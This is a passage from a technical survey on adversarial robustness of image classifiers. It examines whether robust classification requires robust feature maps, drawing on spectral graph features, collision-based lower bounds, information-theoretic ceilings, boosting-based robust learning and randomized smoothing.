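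In their experiments, such a condition missed most of the pictures that withstood attack. They took a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, froze its features and trained a linear head for CIFAR-10. The resulting classifier had a robust accuracy of 42.2%. The condition held for 13.4% of the pictures, and the classifier was robust on all of them. On about two thirds of the pictures that withstood attack, an attacker could move the feature vector further than the distance to the nearest boundary, but the label did not change. The condition allows for movement straight towards the boundary, which a real perturbation may not be able to produce.

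This is evidence against one strict version of the internal reading, in which "robust" means the features move less than the distance to the boundary. It is only weak evidence against the reading in general, because the features came from adversarial training and may well be robust by a looser standard.

The same experiments show that robustness depends on both the head and the data. When Nern and colleagues added a penalty on large weights, the head's Lipschitz constant fell by about half. The average increase in loss under attack fell from 0.74 to 0.46, although the features were identical. A feature map can also be robust on one distribution of inputs and not on another. For a network adversarially trained on ImageNet, the average worst-case movement of the features was 1.27 on ImageNet pictures and 15.7 on enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures. A linear head for CIFAR-10 on these features had 92%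 ordinary accuracy and 16% robust accuracy.

The bound is a guarantee only if the tolerance has a proven value, and running an attack can't prove one. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) proves one by averaging a network's feature vector over many copies of the input with Gaussian noise added. If the original vectors have length 1 and the noise has standard deviation σ, an ℓ2 perturbation of size ε moves the average by at most about 0.8ε/σ. The paper states its guarantee as a lower limit on the cosine similarity between the features before and after an attack.

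Smoothing works on any network, however fragile, so robust feature maps are easy to produce. It is harder to keep the information that distinguishes one picture from another. If noise scrambles the original features, their averages for different pictures end up close together, the margins shrink, and the second term of the bound grows.

### Features from a graph of distances

Garg and colleagues looked for robust features that don't depend on having a classifier already. They start from a dataset of n points and join two points with an edge if the distance between them is at most a threshold T. A feature assigns a number vᵢ to each point, and a natural measure of its roughness is

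$$Q(v)=\sum_{\text{edges }(i,j)}(v_i-v_j)^2.$$

A feature with low roughness gives similar values to nearby points, which is roughly what robustness requires. The values must sum to 0 and their squares must sum to 1, which rules out constant features.

The smoothest feature that meets these conditions can be found from the graph's Laplacian, the n × n matrix with each point's number of neighbours on the diagonal, −1 for each joined pair and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying this matrix by v on both sides gives Q(v). The matrix's smallest eigenvalue is always 0, for the constant vector. The second eigenvalue, λ₂, is the lowest roughness of any allowed feature, and the second eigenvector achieves it. Garg and colleagues use this eigenvector as their robust feature. The third eigenvalue, λ₃, is the lowest roughness of any allowed feature uncorrelated with the second eigenvector.

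Their simplest example has two clusters. Points in the same cluster are at most 4ε apart, and points in different clusters are at least 10ε apart. The graph connects points at most 6ε apart, so it has two separate pieces. The second eigenvector is 1/√n on one piece and −1/√n on the other, with a roughness of 0. If an attacker moves every point by ε, each distance changes by at most 2ε. Distances within a cluster are still at most 6ε and distances between clusters are still at least 8ε, so the graph, and therefore the feature, doesn't change.

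Most datasets are less tidy, and perturbations add or remove some edges. Theorem 1 of the paper bounds the effect. Let a minus sign mark eigenvalues of the graph with threshold T − 2ε, and a plus sign those of the graph with threshold T + 2ε. If the attacker moves every point by at most ε, the list of feature values moves in ℓ2 distance by at most

$$2\sqrt2\,\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_2^+-\lambda_2^-}{\lambda_3^--\lambda_2^-}},$$

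apart from a possible reversal of all the signs at once, which makes no difference to a linear head trained on the reversed values.

The proof uses the fact that the perturbed graph includes every edge of the sparser fixed graph and no edge missing from the denser one. Extra edges can only add to the roughness, so the perturbed eigenvector has a roughness of at most λ₂⁺ on the sparser graph. The proof then splits this eigenvector into a part along the sparser graph's second eigenvector and a perpendicular part of length β. The perpendicular part adds at least λ₃⁻ to the roughness per unit of squared length, compared with λ₂⁻ for the first part, so β² can't exceed the ratio under the square root. The perturbed eigenvector is therefore close to the sparser graph's second eigenvector. The same argument applies to the original eigenvector, and adding the two distances gives the bound.

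Two vectors of length 1 are at most √2 apart if we can flip the sign of one, so the theorem is informative only if the ratio is below 1/4. To guarantee a tolerance of 0.1, the ratio has to be at most about 1/800. This requires the second eigenvalue to barely change when the threshold changes, and the third to be much larger than the second, as in a dataset with one clear gap.

### What Theorem 4 adds to the existence reading

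The label argument shows only that a robust classifier is its own robust feature. Theorem 4 of Garg and colleagues is more substantial. Suppose that some function on the dataset, found by any method, meets the variance condition and is robust at radius ε with tolerance δ. Then the second eigenvector of the graph with threshold 2ε/3 is robust at radius ε/6, with tolerance

$$\delta'=\delta\,\sqrt{\frac{8(d+1)}{\lambda_3-\lambda_2}}.$$

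Here d is the largest number of neighbours that any point has within ε, and the two eigenvalues belong to the graph with threshold ε/3. So if any robust function exists, a standard calculation on the distances also produces one, though it may be less robust.

An attacker who can move points by ε can swap any two that are within ε of each other. By Vizing's theorem, the edges of a graph can be sorted into d + 1 groups so that no two edges in a group share a point. The attacker can then swap the ends of every edge in a group at once. Because the given function is robust, its squared differences across that group's edges add up to at most δ². The function's total roughness over all the groups is therefore at most (d + 1)δ². The second eigenvector of the graph with threshold ε is at least as smooth, and substituting this bound into Theorem 1 gives the result.

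The radius shrinks to a sixth, and for a large dataset the tolerance grows by a factor of at least about √8, or 2.8, because λ₃ can't be much larger than the number of neighbours. Two tight, well-separated clusters achieve this minimum. If the graph with threshold ε/3 has three or more separate pieces, λ₂ and λ₃ are both 0 and the theorem gives no guarantee.

Real images are probably in that last situation. In one MNIST experiment, Garg and colleagues connected images up to 9 apart in ℓ2 distance. But for attacks of size 1, Theorem 4 needs a graph that is well connected at a threshold of 1/3, where almost no image would have a neighbour. They say the theorem would often need an extremely large dataset and is mainly of theoretical interest for now. One of the paper's reviewers called the bounds very loose and asked whether they were useful at all.

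A robust classifier can supply the function that the theorem starts from. Suppose that the two classes are balanced and the classifier's label is unstable on a share γ of the data. Give each point the value 1/√n or −1/√n according to its label, so that the squares add up to 1. An attack can flip at most γn labels, and each flip changes a value by 2/√n. The list of values then moves by at most

$$\sqrt{\gamma n\cdot\frac{4}{n}}=2\sqrt{\gamma}.$$

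A failure probability γ of 1% gives a tolerance of 0.2. With the minimum factor of √8, the spectral feature's tolerance is about 0.57. The guarantee becomes vacuous when this tolerance reaches √2, at γ = 1/16, or about 6%. The best CIFAR-10 classifiers fail on about a quarter of pictures, so the theorem would guarantee nothing for them even if the data were ideally clustered.

### Robust features that ignore the label

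Spectral features depend only on distances, so they may be unrelated to the label. Suppose a dataset contains trucks and frogs, photographed by day and by night, which form four tight clusters of equal size. Trucks and frogs in the same light are 3ε apart, while day and night pictures are at least 10ε apart. With a threshold of 6ε, the graph has two pieces, one for day and one for night. The second eigenvector gives a perfectly robust feature that separates day from night but has zero correlation with the label. A robust classifier of trucks and frogs still exists, because 3ε is more than twice the perturbation radius.

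A threshold of 2ε would separate all four clusters, and three eigenvectors together would then identify the cluster and hence the label. The threshold determines which differences the features capture. One reviewer asked whether there was a constructive way to pick it.

Theorem 4 doesn't apply to this example, because the graph with threshold ε/3 has four pieces. When the theorem gives a meaningful guarantee for a robust classifier, the steps of its proof imply that the spectral feature must contain label information. The classifier's labels and the spectral feature both have low roughness, and a large gap between λ₂ and λ₃ allows only one smooth direction, so both must lie close to it. Their correlation, ignoring sign, is at least 1 − δ′²/4. With a γ of 1% and the minimum factor, this bound is 0.92.

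### Two concentric spheres

The best-known test case for these ideas is the concentric-spheres task described earlier, with radii of 1 and 1.3. It comes from *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, by Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018). They trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million fresh ones. Yet a gradient search restricted to the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

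They also proved that any classifier with a fixed share of errors on the inner sphere has this kind of vulnerability. The argument is isoperimetric, like the one for bit strings. In 500 dimensions, if a classifier is wrong on 1% of the sphere, the average point is within roughly 0.1 of a mistake, however the mistakes are arranged.

A classifier with far fewer errors can escape this limit, and one built on Garg and colleagues' spectral map does. The map works because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. Two points on the inner sphere are therefore about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart, and a point on one sphere is about 1.64 from a point on the other. Under the theorem, the attacker can move an input on these spheres by 0.0375, and the map joins points that are within 1.41 + 2 × 0.0375 ≈ 1.49 of each other. This threshold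 joins all the inner points to one another and leaves every outer point isolated.

The method computes features for a new input by adding it to the graph. An inner point joins the cluster and an outer point connects to nothing, even after a shift of 0.0375. Points on the same sphere therefore get the same feature vector, with rare exceptions. A nearest-neighbour classifier fails on the same data because an outer point is usually closer to inner points than to other outer points.

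The guarantee requires a very large number of dimensions because its proof assumes that every pair of inner training points is at most 1.41 + 0.0375 apart. In 500 dimensions, more than a tenth of pairs are farther apart than that. With 100 training points on each sphere, all pairs are likely to be close enough only above about 6,000 dimensions.

Garg and colleagues present the spheres as a case where their method gives a robust classifier and other common methods do not. The comparison with neural networks is less clear, because the errors that Gilmer and colleagues found were at a distance of 0.18, almost five times 0.0375. That figure doesn't cover perturbations that leave the sphere, which might succeed at shorter distances.

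A much simpler feature, the length of the input vector, does better than either. The length is 1 on one sphere and 1.3 on the other, and a perturbation of size ε changes it by at most ε. A head that compares the length with 1.15 therefore has no robust error at any radius below 0.15, and no classifier can do better because the spheres are only 0.3 apart. The spectral guarantee covers a quarter of that radius. *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) starts from an accurate classifier instead of a graph. It also falls short of the optimal radius on these spheres, by a factor that grows as the original classifier's error shrinks relative to the target robust error.

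The learned reading is false for this task, because length is a fixed feature that needs no data and only the threshold has to come from training. Gilmer and colleagues' results also show that training can miss such a feature even when the network can represent it. Their network rotates the input, computes a weighted sum of the squared coordinates, and compares the sum with 1. It makes no errors if all 500 weights lie between 0.59 and 1. Training found such weights with unlimited data, but with a million examples it left most of the weights outside that range, although the network made no errors on 20 million test points. When they started training from a perfect solution, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps.

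But spheres are a poor guide to images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data and whose average distance from an image is 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance was only 1.3. The geometry of the digits therefore seems to allow much more robustness than ordinary training achieves.

### Spectral features on handwritten digits

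Garg and colleagues evaluated their features on 11,000 MNIST images, using 1,000 of them for testing. They built the graph from all the images, took the 20 eigenvectors after the constant one, and trained a linear head on the 20 numbers this gave for each image. In a second version, they joined every pair of images with an edge whose weight decreases with distance. For comparison, they adversarially trained a network with one hidden layer of 200 units. The weighted version was more accurate than this network for large enough perturbations.

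That result is weak evidence of robustness because the spectral classifier faced only a transfer attack. Computing gradients through the graph and its eigenvectors is extremely compute-intensive, so Garg and colleagues tested both models on images built to fool the adversarially trained network. They acknowledge that stronger attacks might lower the spectral classifier's accuracy and that convolutional networks might do better, and they describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

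In their other experiment, they tested whether the eigenvalues predict how robust a network can be on a given dataset. For each of the 45 pairs of digits, they computed the ratio from Theorem 1 and adversarially trained a network with 50 hidden units to separate the two digits. They then compared the ratio with the network's error under ℓ2 attacks of size 1. The correlation was 0.52 after they removed one outlier, so the ratio accounts for about a quarter of the variation in error between pairs. They call this "not too strong", and a reviewer found the plot unconvincing. Since the networks worked directly from pixels, even a strong correlation would have shown only that some pairs of digits are easier to separate robustly, not that the networks had learned anything like the spectral features.

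## Limits on any classifier built on a fixed feature map

When a classifier with unstable features fails under attack, the fault may lie in the feature map or in the head. One way to tell which is to freeze the map and find the lowest robust error that any head could achieve with it. If that error were high for every map whose features change a lot under attack, then robust classification would require a robust feature map.

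*A Theoretical Perspective on the Robustness of Feature Extractors* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Zhao, 2023) calculates this limit for finite datasets with two classes. The limit depends on whether an attacker can give inputs of different classes exactly the same features.

### Collisions and the conflict graph

Suppose an attacker can create a collision by altering a picture of a truck and a picture of a frog, each within the radius, so that both have the same feature vector z. The head receives z in both cases and returns the same label, which is wrong for at least one of them. The two altered pictures may look quite different, because only their features have to match.

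The conflict graph has a point for every input in the dataset and an edge for every collision. Let q be the lowest probability that the head gives to an input's correct class under any allowed perturbation. If inputs u and v collide, their values must satisfy

$$q_u+q_v\le 1.$$

Bhagoji and colleagues prove that for any list of values between 0 and 1 that satisfies this inequality on every edge, some head achieves it. At each feature vector, that head gives the first class the highest q of any first-class input that an attacker could move there, and gives the second class the rest. The graph therefore determines exactly how well the best head can do.

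The number of failures depends on how the collisions overlap. If one truck collides with 50 frogs, a head can misclassify the truck and label all the frogs correctly. If 50 trucks each collide with a different frog, the head must fail on at least 50 inputs. For two classes, the smallest possible number of failures equals the largest number of collisions that have no inputs in common, by König's theorem.

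The conflict graph comes from earlier work on classifiers in general. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) assumes no fixed feature map, and two inputs conflict only if an attacker can turn both into the same image. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) extends this to more classes, where an attacker may be able to turn three inputs of different classes into the same image. Their three values of q must then add up to at most 1, while the pairwise constraints alone would allow 0.5 each, or 1.5 in total. In the paper's experiments, adding these constraints barely changed the bounds. The paper also found a large gap between current robust classifiers and the best possible one, so overlap between the classes doesn't explain most of their robust error.

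### The radius at which two inputs collide

For each pair of inputs, Bhagoji and colleagues define an induced distance, which is the smallest radius at which the pair collides:

$$\varepsilon^*_\varphi(u,v)=\inf_{\varphi(\tilde u)=\varphi(\tilde v)}\ \max\big(\|u-\tilde u\|,\ \|v-\tilde v\|\big).$$

If the map is injective, meaning that it never gives two different inputs the same features, then a collision requires changing u and v into the same input. Moving both to their midpoint keeps the larger of the two changes as small as possible, so the induced distance is half the distance between u and v.

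A linear map, φ(x) = Lx + k, has a closed form for ℓ2 perturbations. The singular value decomposition L = UΣVᵀ, with the zero singular values left out, splits the map into three steps. Vᵀ extracts the components of the input that affect the features, Σ stretches or shrinks each of them, and U rotates the result. The induced distance is

$$\varepsilon^*_\varphi(u,v)=\tfrac12\,\|V^{\mathsf T}(v-u)\|_2.$$

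Take u = (0, 0) and v = (3, 4), which are 5 apart. Their collision radius is 2.5 when the features are the inputs themselves. With a map that keeps only the first coordinate, Vᵀ(v − u) is 3 and the radius falls to 1.5. An attacker can then move u to (1.5, 0) and v to (1.5, 4), which are still 4 apart but both have the feature 1.5.

The singular values in Σ don't appear in the formula. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1,000 makes the feature move 1,000 times as far under attack, but the collision radius is still 1.5.

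The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much dimension reduction shrinks the collision radius. If a linear layer projects the 784 pixel values of an MNIST digit onto 300 random directions, the radius for a typical pair shrinks by a factor of about √(300/784), or 0.62. If it projects the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture onto 10 random directions, the factor is about 0.06. The directions in a trained layer aren't random, so these figures are only a rough guide.

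### What a ReLU layer discards

Most image networks follow each linear layer with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. Bhagoji and colleagues give a two-dimensional example with u = (1, 4) and v = (9, −5). Without the ReLU, the collision radius would be half the distance between u and v, which is 12.04 / 2 = 6.02. With it, the radius is 5. The attacker moves u to (4, 0) and v to (4, −5), and the ReLU turns both into (4, 0). The attacker doesn't have to change the −5 because the ReLU sets it to zero.

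A wide enough ReLU layer can avoid losing information. The map from x to the pair ReLU(x), ReLU(−x) has twice as many outputs as inputs, and subtracting the second half from the first recovers x. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) proves that no narrower ReLU layer is injective on all inputs. Layers with random weights need more outputs, and *The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer* (2026) puts the threshold at about 6.7 times the number of inputs. For MNIST's 784 pixels, that means at least 1,568 outputs for a carefully structured layer and about 5,250 for a random one. A layer below these widths maps some different inputs to the same output, though those inputs are not necessarily close enough to real digits for an attacker to use.

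For networks with several ReLU layers, there is no closed form, but the network is linear within any region where the same ReLUs are active. Finding the nearest collision within such a region is a convex problem that can be solved exactly. Bhagoji and colleagues' algorithm starts from the midpoint of the two inputs, solves this problem, and crosses into a neighbouring region when that could bring the collision closer. The algorithm may stop at a collision that isn't the nearest and so leave some edges out of the graph. The result is still a valid lower bound on the loss, because missing edges can only make the head's task look easier. Bhagoji and colleagues also adapted a gradient attack similar to PGD to the same search, but it was far less effective.

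### Layer by layer on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

Bhagoji and colleagues applied the method to two-class problems from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in the same format. Their main network has layers of 300, 200 and 2 units. They froze it after each step and computed the lowest cross-entropy loss that any head could achieve on the training pictures, for ℓ2 radii from 2 to 6. The highest possible value is ln 2, or about 0.69, the loss of a head that always gives both classes a probability of one half.

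| Network frozen after | Change in the lowest achievable loss |
|---|---|
| First linear layer (784 to 300) | jumps above the limit for the raw pictures |
| First ReLU | rises significantly again |
| Second linear layer (300 to 200) | rises little |
| Second ReLU | rises measurably, mainly after standard training |

The first two increases appeared after both standard and adversarial training. Networks with layers half or a quarter as wide had less robust features. By contrast, the first linear layer of a convolutional network, which has many more outputs than inputs, caused no loss of robustness. Bhagoji and colleagues conclude that the loss comes from steps that reduce the effective dimension of the data.

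Features from adversarially trained networks also allowed a lower loss than those from standard networks. Training at a larger radius usually helped, with diminishing returns, but some layers were less robust than when trained at a smaller radius. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises changes in the network's output under attack. The first linear layer of networks trained this way differed significantly in robustness from that of networks trained with ordinary adversarial training, but the difference had largely disappeared by the second ReLU.

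These results support a modest version of the training reading, in which adversarial training on small networks produces maps with fewer collisions within reach. They don't show that the features move less. The networks are also very small by current standards, and the method can't handle networks with attention, such as vision transformers.

### A ceiling from mutual information

Zhu and colleagues derive a different limit for any head, based on their measure of vulnerability. Let I_worst be the mutual information between the input and its features after the attack that reduces it most, which equals the original information minus the vulnerability. For k equally common classes, every head satisfies

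$$\text{robust error}\ \ge\ 1-\frac{I_{\text{worst}}+\ln 2}{\ln k}.$$

The proof has three steps. First, robust error equals the highest ordinary error over all the input distributions the attacker can produce. Second, Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, sets a minimum error for guessing the class from a signal with limited information about it. Third, processing can't create information, so the head's output has no more information about the class than the features have about the perturbed input.

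With ten classes, ln k is 2.30 and ln 2 is 0.69. If an attack can destroy all the information, robust accuracy is at most 0.69/2.30, or 30%. The most robust representation that Zhu and colleagues measured came from an adversarially trained DenseNet on CIFAR-10, with an estimated I_worst of 1.08 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Its robust accuracy is at most (1.08 + 0.69)/2.30, or 77%. When I_worst is above 1.61 nats, the bound exceeds 100% and the theorem places no limit on robust accuracy.

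Zhu and colleagues compared these ceilings with the accuracy of real networks under attack, using each network's class scores as the features. For standard networks, the ceiling was about 30% and the measured robust accuracy was close to 0%. For adversarially trained networks, the figures were about 75% and 50%. They call the bound reasonably tight.

The comparison for standard networks is weak evidence of that, because the formula gives 30% for ten classes whenever no information is left. The true ceiling in that case is 10%, since a head with no information can do no better than always giving the same answer. The extra 20 points arise because the theorem simplifies Fano's inequality by replacing one term with its largest possible value, ln 2. The full inequality gives exactly 10% at zero information, and about 72% instead of 77% for the DenseNet.

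The estimates of I_worst may also be wrong in either direction. The neural network that estimates the information can miss some of it, which makes the ceiling too low, and the search for the worst attack can miss stronger attacks, which makes the ceiling too high. The first error can be large. If 10,000 equally likely pictures all have different feature vectors after the attack, however close together, the true information is ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats, far above the 1.61 nats at which the bound stops ruling anything out.

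With two classes, the bound is never informative, because ln k equals ln 2 and the minimum error comes out as zero or less. *Learning Robust and Privacy-Preserving Representations via Information Theory* (Zhang, Noorbakhsh et al., 2024) adds a separate theorem for two classes, in which the information is conditional on a private attribute such as gender. Its lower bound on robust error is the vulnerability minus the original information, all divided by ln 2. But no attack can destroy more information than there was, so this bound can't be above zero either.

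### Training a new head on frozen features

A theorem about the best possible head doesn't establish whether training would find it. Zhu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training a feature map without labels, freezing it, and then training a small two-layer head. With standard training for both parts, accuracy was 58.8% on unaltered pictures and 0.2% under a PGD attack. Adversarial training of the head alone raised accuracy under attack to 15.1% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures to 29.8%. When they also trained the map to retain information under attack, an adversarially trained head reached 31.5% accuracy under attack and 52.3% on unaltered pictures.

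On MNIST, an adversarially trained linear head on the standard features was 11.35% accurate with and without an attack. That is exactly the share of ones in the test set, so the head had presumably learned to predict "1" for every image.

Features from image generators seem to have similar limits. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trained a linear head on the frozen features of a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise. Earlier work found such classifiers nearly as robust as adversarially trained networks, but it added fresh random noise at test time, which makes robustness hard to measure. With the noise fixed, the features needed robust training to be competitive.

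Zhu and colleagues tried two simple kinds of head on the vulnerable features, and adversarial training didn't find a robust classifier with either. They conclude that none can be found on those features, which is a broader claim than the experiment supports. The cause might be collisions, or a good head might exist that is too complicated for these architectures or too hard to train.

### Does one unnecessary feature make a classifier vulnerable?

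Wang and colleagues make a much stronger claim about feature maps. They judge perturbations by the features of an ideal observer, such as a human annotator, so an attacker can freely change anything the observer ignores. According to their Corollary 5.1, if the classifier's map includes all the observer's features and at least one more, the classifier is not robust, however accurate it is. They also say that the head doesn't affect robustness in this sense.

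The corollary makes three assumptions. First, the feature spaces of the classifier and the observer are Euclidean, and the classifier's contains the observer's. Second, distance in both spaces is measured by a norm, such as the ℓ2 norm. Third, the classifier is continuous almost everywhere, which in the paper means that inputs with sufficiently similar features get the same label, except on a set of probability zero.

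A simple classifier satisfies all three and contradicts the corollary. The observer labels each input by the sign of a number, a. The classifier's feature map computes a and an irrelevant number, b, but its head gives b zero weight and outputs the sign of a. An attacker can change b by a million without the observer noticing, which moves the feature vector by a million but doesn't change the label. The classifier always agrees with the observer, so it is robust by the paper's definition despite the unnecessary feature.

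The mistake is in the proof of Theorem 4.4, which implies the corollary. The continuity assumption implies that inputs with similar features get the same label. The proof instead uses the claim that inputs with very different features get different labels, which is false for any head that ignores a feature.

A weaker claim still holds. If b can change without limit, any nonzero weight on b, however small, makes the classifier vulnerable. Suppose the head outputs the sign of a + 0.001b. For an input with a = 2, lowering b to just below −2,000 makes the sum negative, and the observer sees no change. The danger is smaller when perturbations are limited to a pixel radius. If they can change b by at most 10, they change the sum by at most 0.01 through b, which matters only for inputs already very close to the boundary.

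Wang and colleagues illustrate the corollary with a classifier whose boundary depends on both the observer's feature and an unnecessary feature correlated with it. Training could well produce a head that uses both, because the correlated feature helps reduce ordinary error. But that would be a result of training, whereas the corollary is that the feature map alone determines whether the classifier is robust.

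### Class information must survive, but features may move

The theorems on collisions and mutual information require the features to keep enough information under attack for the head to identify the class, but they allow the attack to change the features.

An injective map can stretch distances enormously without adding a single collision. Suppose the input is one number x, spread evenly from 4 to 6 for one class and from −6 to −4 for the other, and the attacker's radius is 0.5. Let the two features be

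$$a=x+100\sin(1000x),\qquad b=x-100\sin(1000x).$$

The sine completes a full cycle whenever x changes by about 0.006, so from any starting point an attacker can move each feature by about 100 or more, which is at least 1.4 times its standard deviation. Both features therefore fail on every input at a tolerance of one standard deviation. But a + b = 2x, so the map is injective, and a linear head that outputs the sign of a + b makes no errors at any radius below 4.

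Like the earlier four-input example, this is a counterexample to the internal reading if "robust" means that features move little relative to their own variation. The example is artificial, and a simple recoding removes the instability, since the average of a and b is x. But if the internal reading allowed any recoding, it would be as trivially true as the existence reading, because the label itself is a recoding of the features.

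Injective maps also occur in practice. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) that transformer language models give different internal representations to different input texts, and they found no collisions in billions of tests on six models. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes invertible image classifiers with roughly the same ImageNet error as ordinary networks. They were still vulnerable, because the predicted label depends on only a few of the network's outputs. An attacker can change the picture without changing that label by altering only the other outputs. Robust error measures the opposite failure, but this one also shows that a lossless map doesn't protect a classifier whose head ignores the relevant information.

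The theorems allow any head, including one with unlimited precision, so a map can have no collisions and still be useless for robust classification in practice. In the earlier example with u = (0, 0) and v = (3, 4), dropping the second coordinate reduced the collision radius from 2.5 to 1.5. Dividing that coordinate by a million instead keeps the map injective and the radius at 2.5. But to use the tiny feature, a head would have to multiply it by a million, along with any rounding error in it. If the inputs are whole numbers, as pixel values are, even the single feature x₁ + √2·x₂ is injective, although no practical head could recover both coordinates from it.

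With linear heads, the distance to the nearest class boundary matters again, as in Nern and colleagues' condition. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) applies the same analysis to frozen speech models. Allowing the head to abstain can also help. *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) proves that such a head may withstand some attacks that move features arbitrarily far.

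When features far outnumber classes, even a linear head is insensitive to most directions in feature space. With ten classes, the label depends only on the differences between ten weighted sums, which involve at most nine independent directions. If the network has 512 features, an attacker could move the feature vector any distance along at least 503 other directions without changing the label.

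## Robust classifiers built from parts that are not robust

The counterexamples to the internal reading so far are small and artificial, with one or two input values and features written by hand. There are also general methods for building a robust classifier from components that fail under attack or that nobody trained to withstand one. One such method is enough to refute the claim that robust classification requires a robust feature map, if the combined classifier is robust and doesn't contain such a map at any stage.

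### Boosting an ordinary learner

*Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2020) presents a method that uses a non-robust learning algorithm as a black box. The algorithm takes labelled examples and returns a classifier with low ordinary error, without accounting for attacks. The method assumes two classes, a finite set of allowed perturbations for each input, and a target class containing a classifier with zero robust error. The method is based on boosting, which trains a series of classifiers, each concentrating on the inputs that earlier ones got wrong.

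1. Replace each training example with all its perturbed versions, each with the original label, and give every version the same weight.
2. Draw a sample according to the weights and run the ordinary learner on it. Repeat until the resulting classifier is wrong on at most a third of the total weight.
3. Reduce the weight of the versions that this classifier got right, and return to step 2.
4. After enough rounds, let all the classifiers vote.

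Boosting theory guarantees that, after 112 ln M rounds on M versions, at least 5/9 of the classifiers are right for each version. The majority vote therefore has no robust error on the training examples.

The individual classifiers can be very fragile. Suppose an attacker can choose among three versions of a picture, including the unaltered one, and three classifiers each mislabel a different version. The attacker can defeat any one classifier, but two of the three are right on every version, so the majority vote is always correct. If we treat the three votes as features and the majority count as the head, switching versions changes two of the three features but not the predicted label. With this split, the example is a counterexample to the internal reading. The theorem doesn't require the individual classifiers to be any more stable than this.

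Robustness enters at step 1. The learner is ordinary, but its training data contain every attack that the classifier will have to withstand.

A vote with no robust error on the training set could still fail on new inputs. To prevent this, Montasser and colleagues put a second layer of boosting around the first. It runs the whole procedure on small subsets of the original examples and combines the resulting classifiers in another vote. They then keep only a small random selection of these classifiers. This can lower the share of correct votes, which was at least 5/9, by less than 1/18, so more than half are still correct. The final classifier depends on only a few of the original examples, which limits how much it can overfit. As a result, the number of training examples needed doesn't depend on the number of perturbations.

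The number of calls to the learner does depend on how many perturbed versions each picture has, and grows with the square of that number's logarithm. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, each of the 3,072 pixel values has up to 17 possible settings, so a picture has up to 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, versions. The natural logarithm of that number is about 8,700. At 112 rounds per unit of logarithm, each layer of boosting takes almost a million rounds, and the two layers together train about a trillion classifiers. Step 1 is even less practical, because no computer can list 10³⁷⁸⁰ pictures. Montasser and colleagues suggest drawing perturbations at random according to their current weights instead, if there is an efficient way to do so. They also prove that some dependence on the logarithm is unavoidable for methods of this kind.

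In practice, a developer usually has an attack that finds one adversarial example at a time. An ordinary learner can need to run this attack as many times as there are perturbations. For an online learner that updates after every mistake and makes a limited number of mistakes in total, the number of runs doesn't depend on the number of perturbations. Montasser's 2023 thesis also covers tasks on which no classifier in the class is perfectly robust.

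### How many examples a robust vote needs

Two papers from 2026 settle how much data robust learning needs in the worst case. The standard measure of a class of classifiers is its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. To reach an ordinary error of η with confidence 1 − α, a learner needs a number of examples proportional to

$$\frac{d+\ln(1/\alpha)}{\eta},$$

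provided that some classifier in the class makes no errors. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that the same formula holds for robust error, whatever perturbations the attacker may use. Only the constant factor may differ. The best earlier bound could grow exponentially with d. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, had proved the same result slightly earlier. Hanneke and Shaeiri also match the ordinary rate when no classifier in the class is perfect.

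Both proofs use a vote among classifiers, each trained to have the lowest possible robust error on its own set of examples. This is an idealised form of adversarial training. But for some classes with a VC dimension of 1, the robust error of a single classifier trained this way stays above a fixed level on new inputs, no matter how many examples it receives.

Hanneke and Shaeiri train one classifier on every subset of the data and take the majority vote. To see why this helps, we can leave out one training example, build the vote from the rest, attack the left-out example, and repeat this for every example. Let q be the number of examples on which the vote fails. At least half of the classifiers in the vote must be wrong on each of these examples, so at least a sixteenth of all subsets give classifiers that are wrong on q/5 or more of them at once. But a classifier can only be wrong on an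 attacked example that its subset left out, and only a fraction 2^(−q/5) of subsets leave out any particular group of q/5 examples. A class with VC dimension d has so few distinct patterns of errors that both bounds can hold only if q is at most 60d. With d = 10 and 60,000 examples, the vote therefore fails on at most 1% of them.

Montasser explains that voting helps because an attacker must fool half of the classifiers at the same time with one perturbation, and so can't just tailor it to the weaknesses of a single classifier. The three-version example works for the same reason.

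A vote over all subsets is impractical, but a random selection of them is enough. The number of voters needed is proportional to the dual VC dimension, which is close to d for many natural classes and exponential in d for others. Montasser proves that any such method that makes fewer calls than this dimension can fail on some classes, however much data it has.

These theorems concern the worst case over all data distributions. Hanneke and Shaeiri note that robust learning needs more data on some distributions, and that adversarially trained classifiers often do much worse on new pictures than on their training set. The theorems also concern the number of examples needed, not computing time, and some tasks that are easy to learn in the ordinary sense are probably computationally intractable to learn robustly.

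### Averaging over noise

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier from any base classifier, without needing a list of attacks. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier is most likely to give under this noise.

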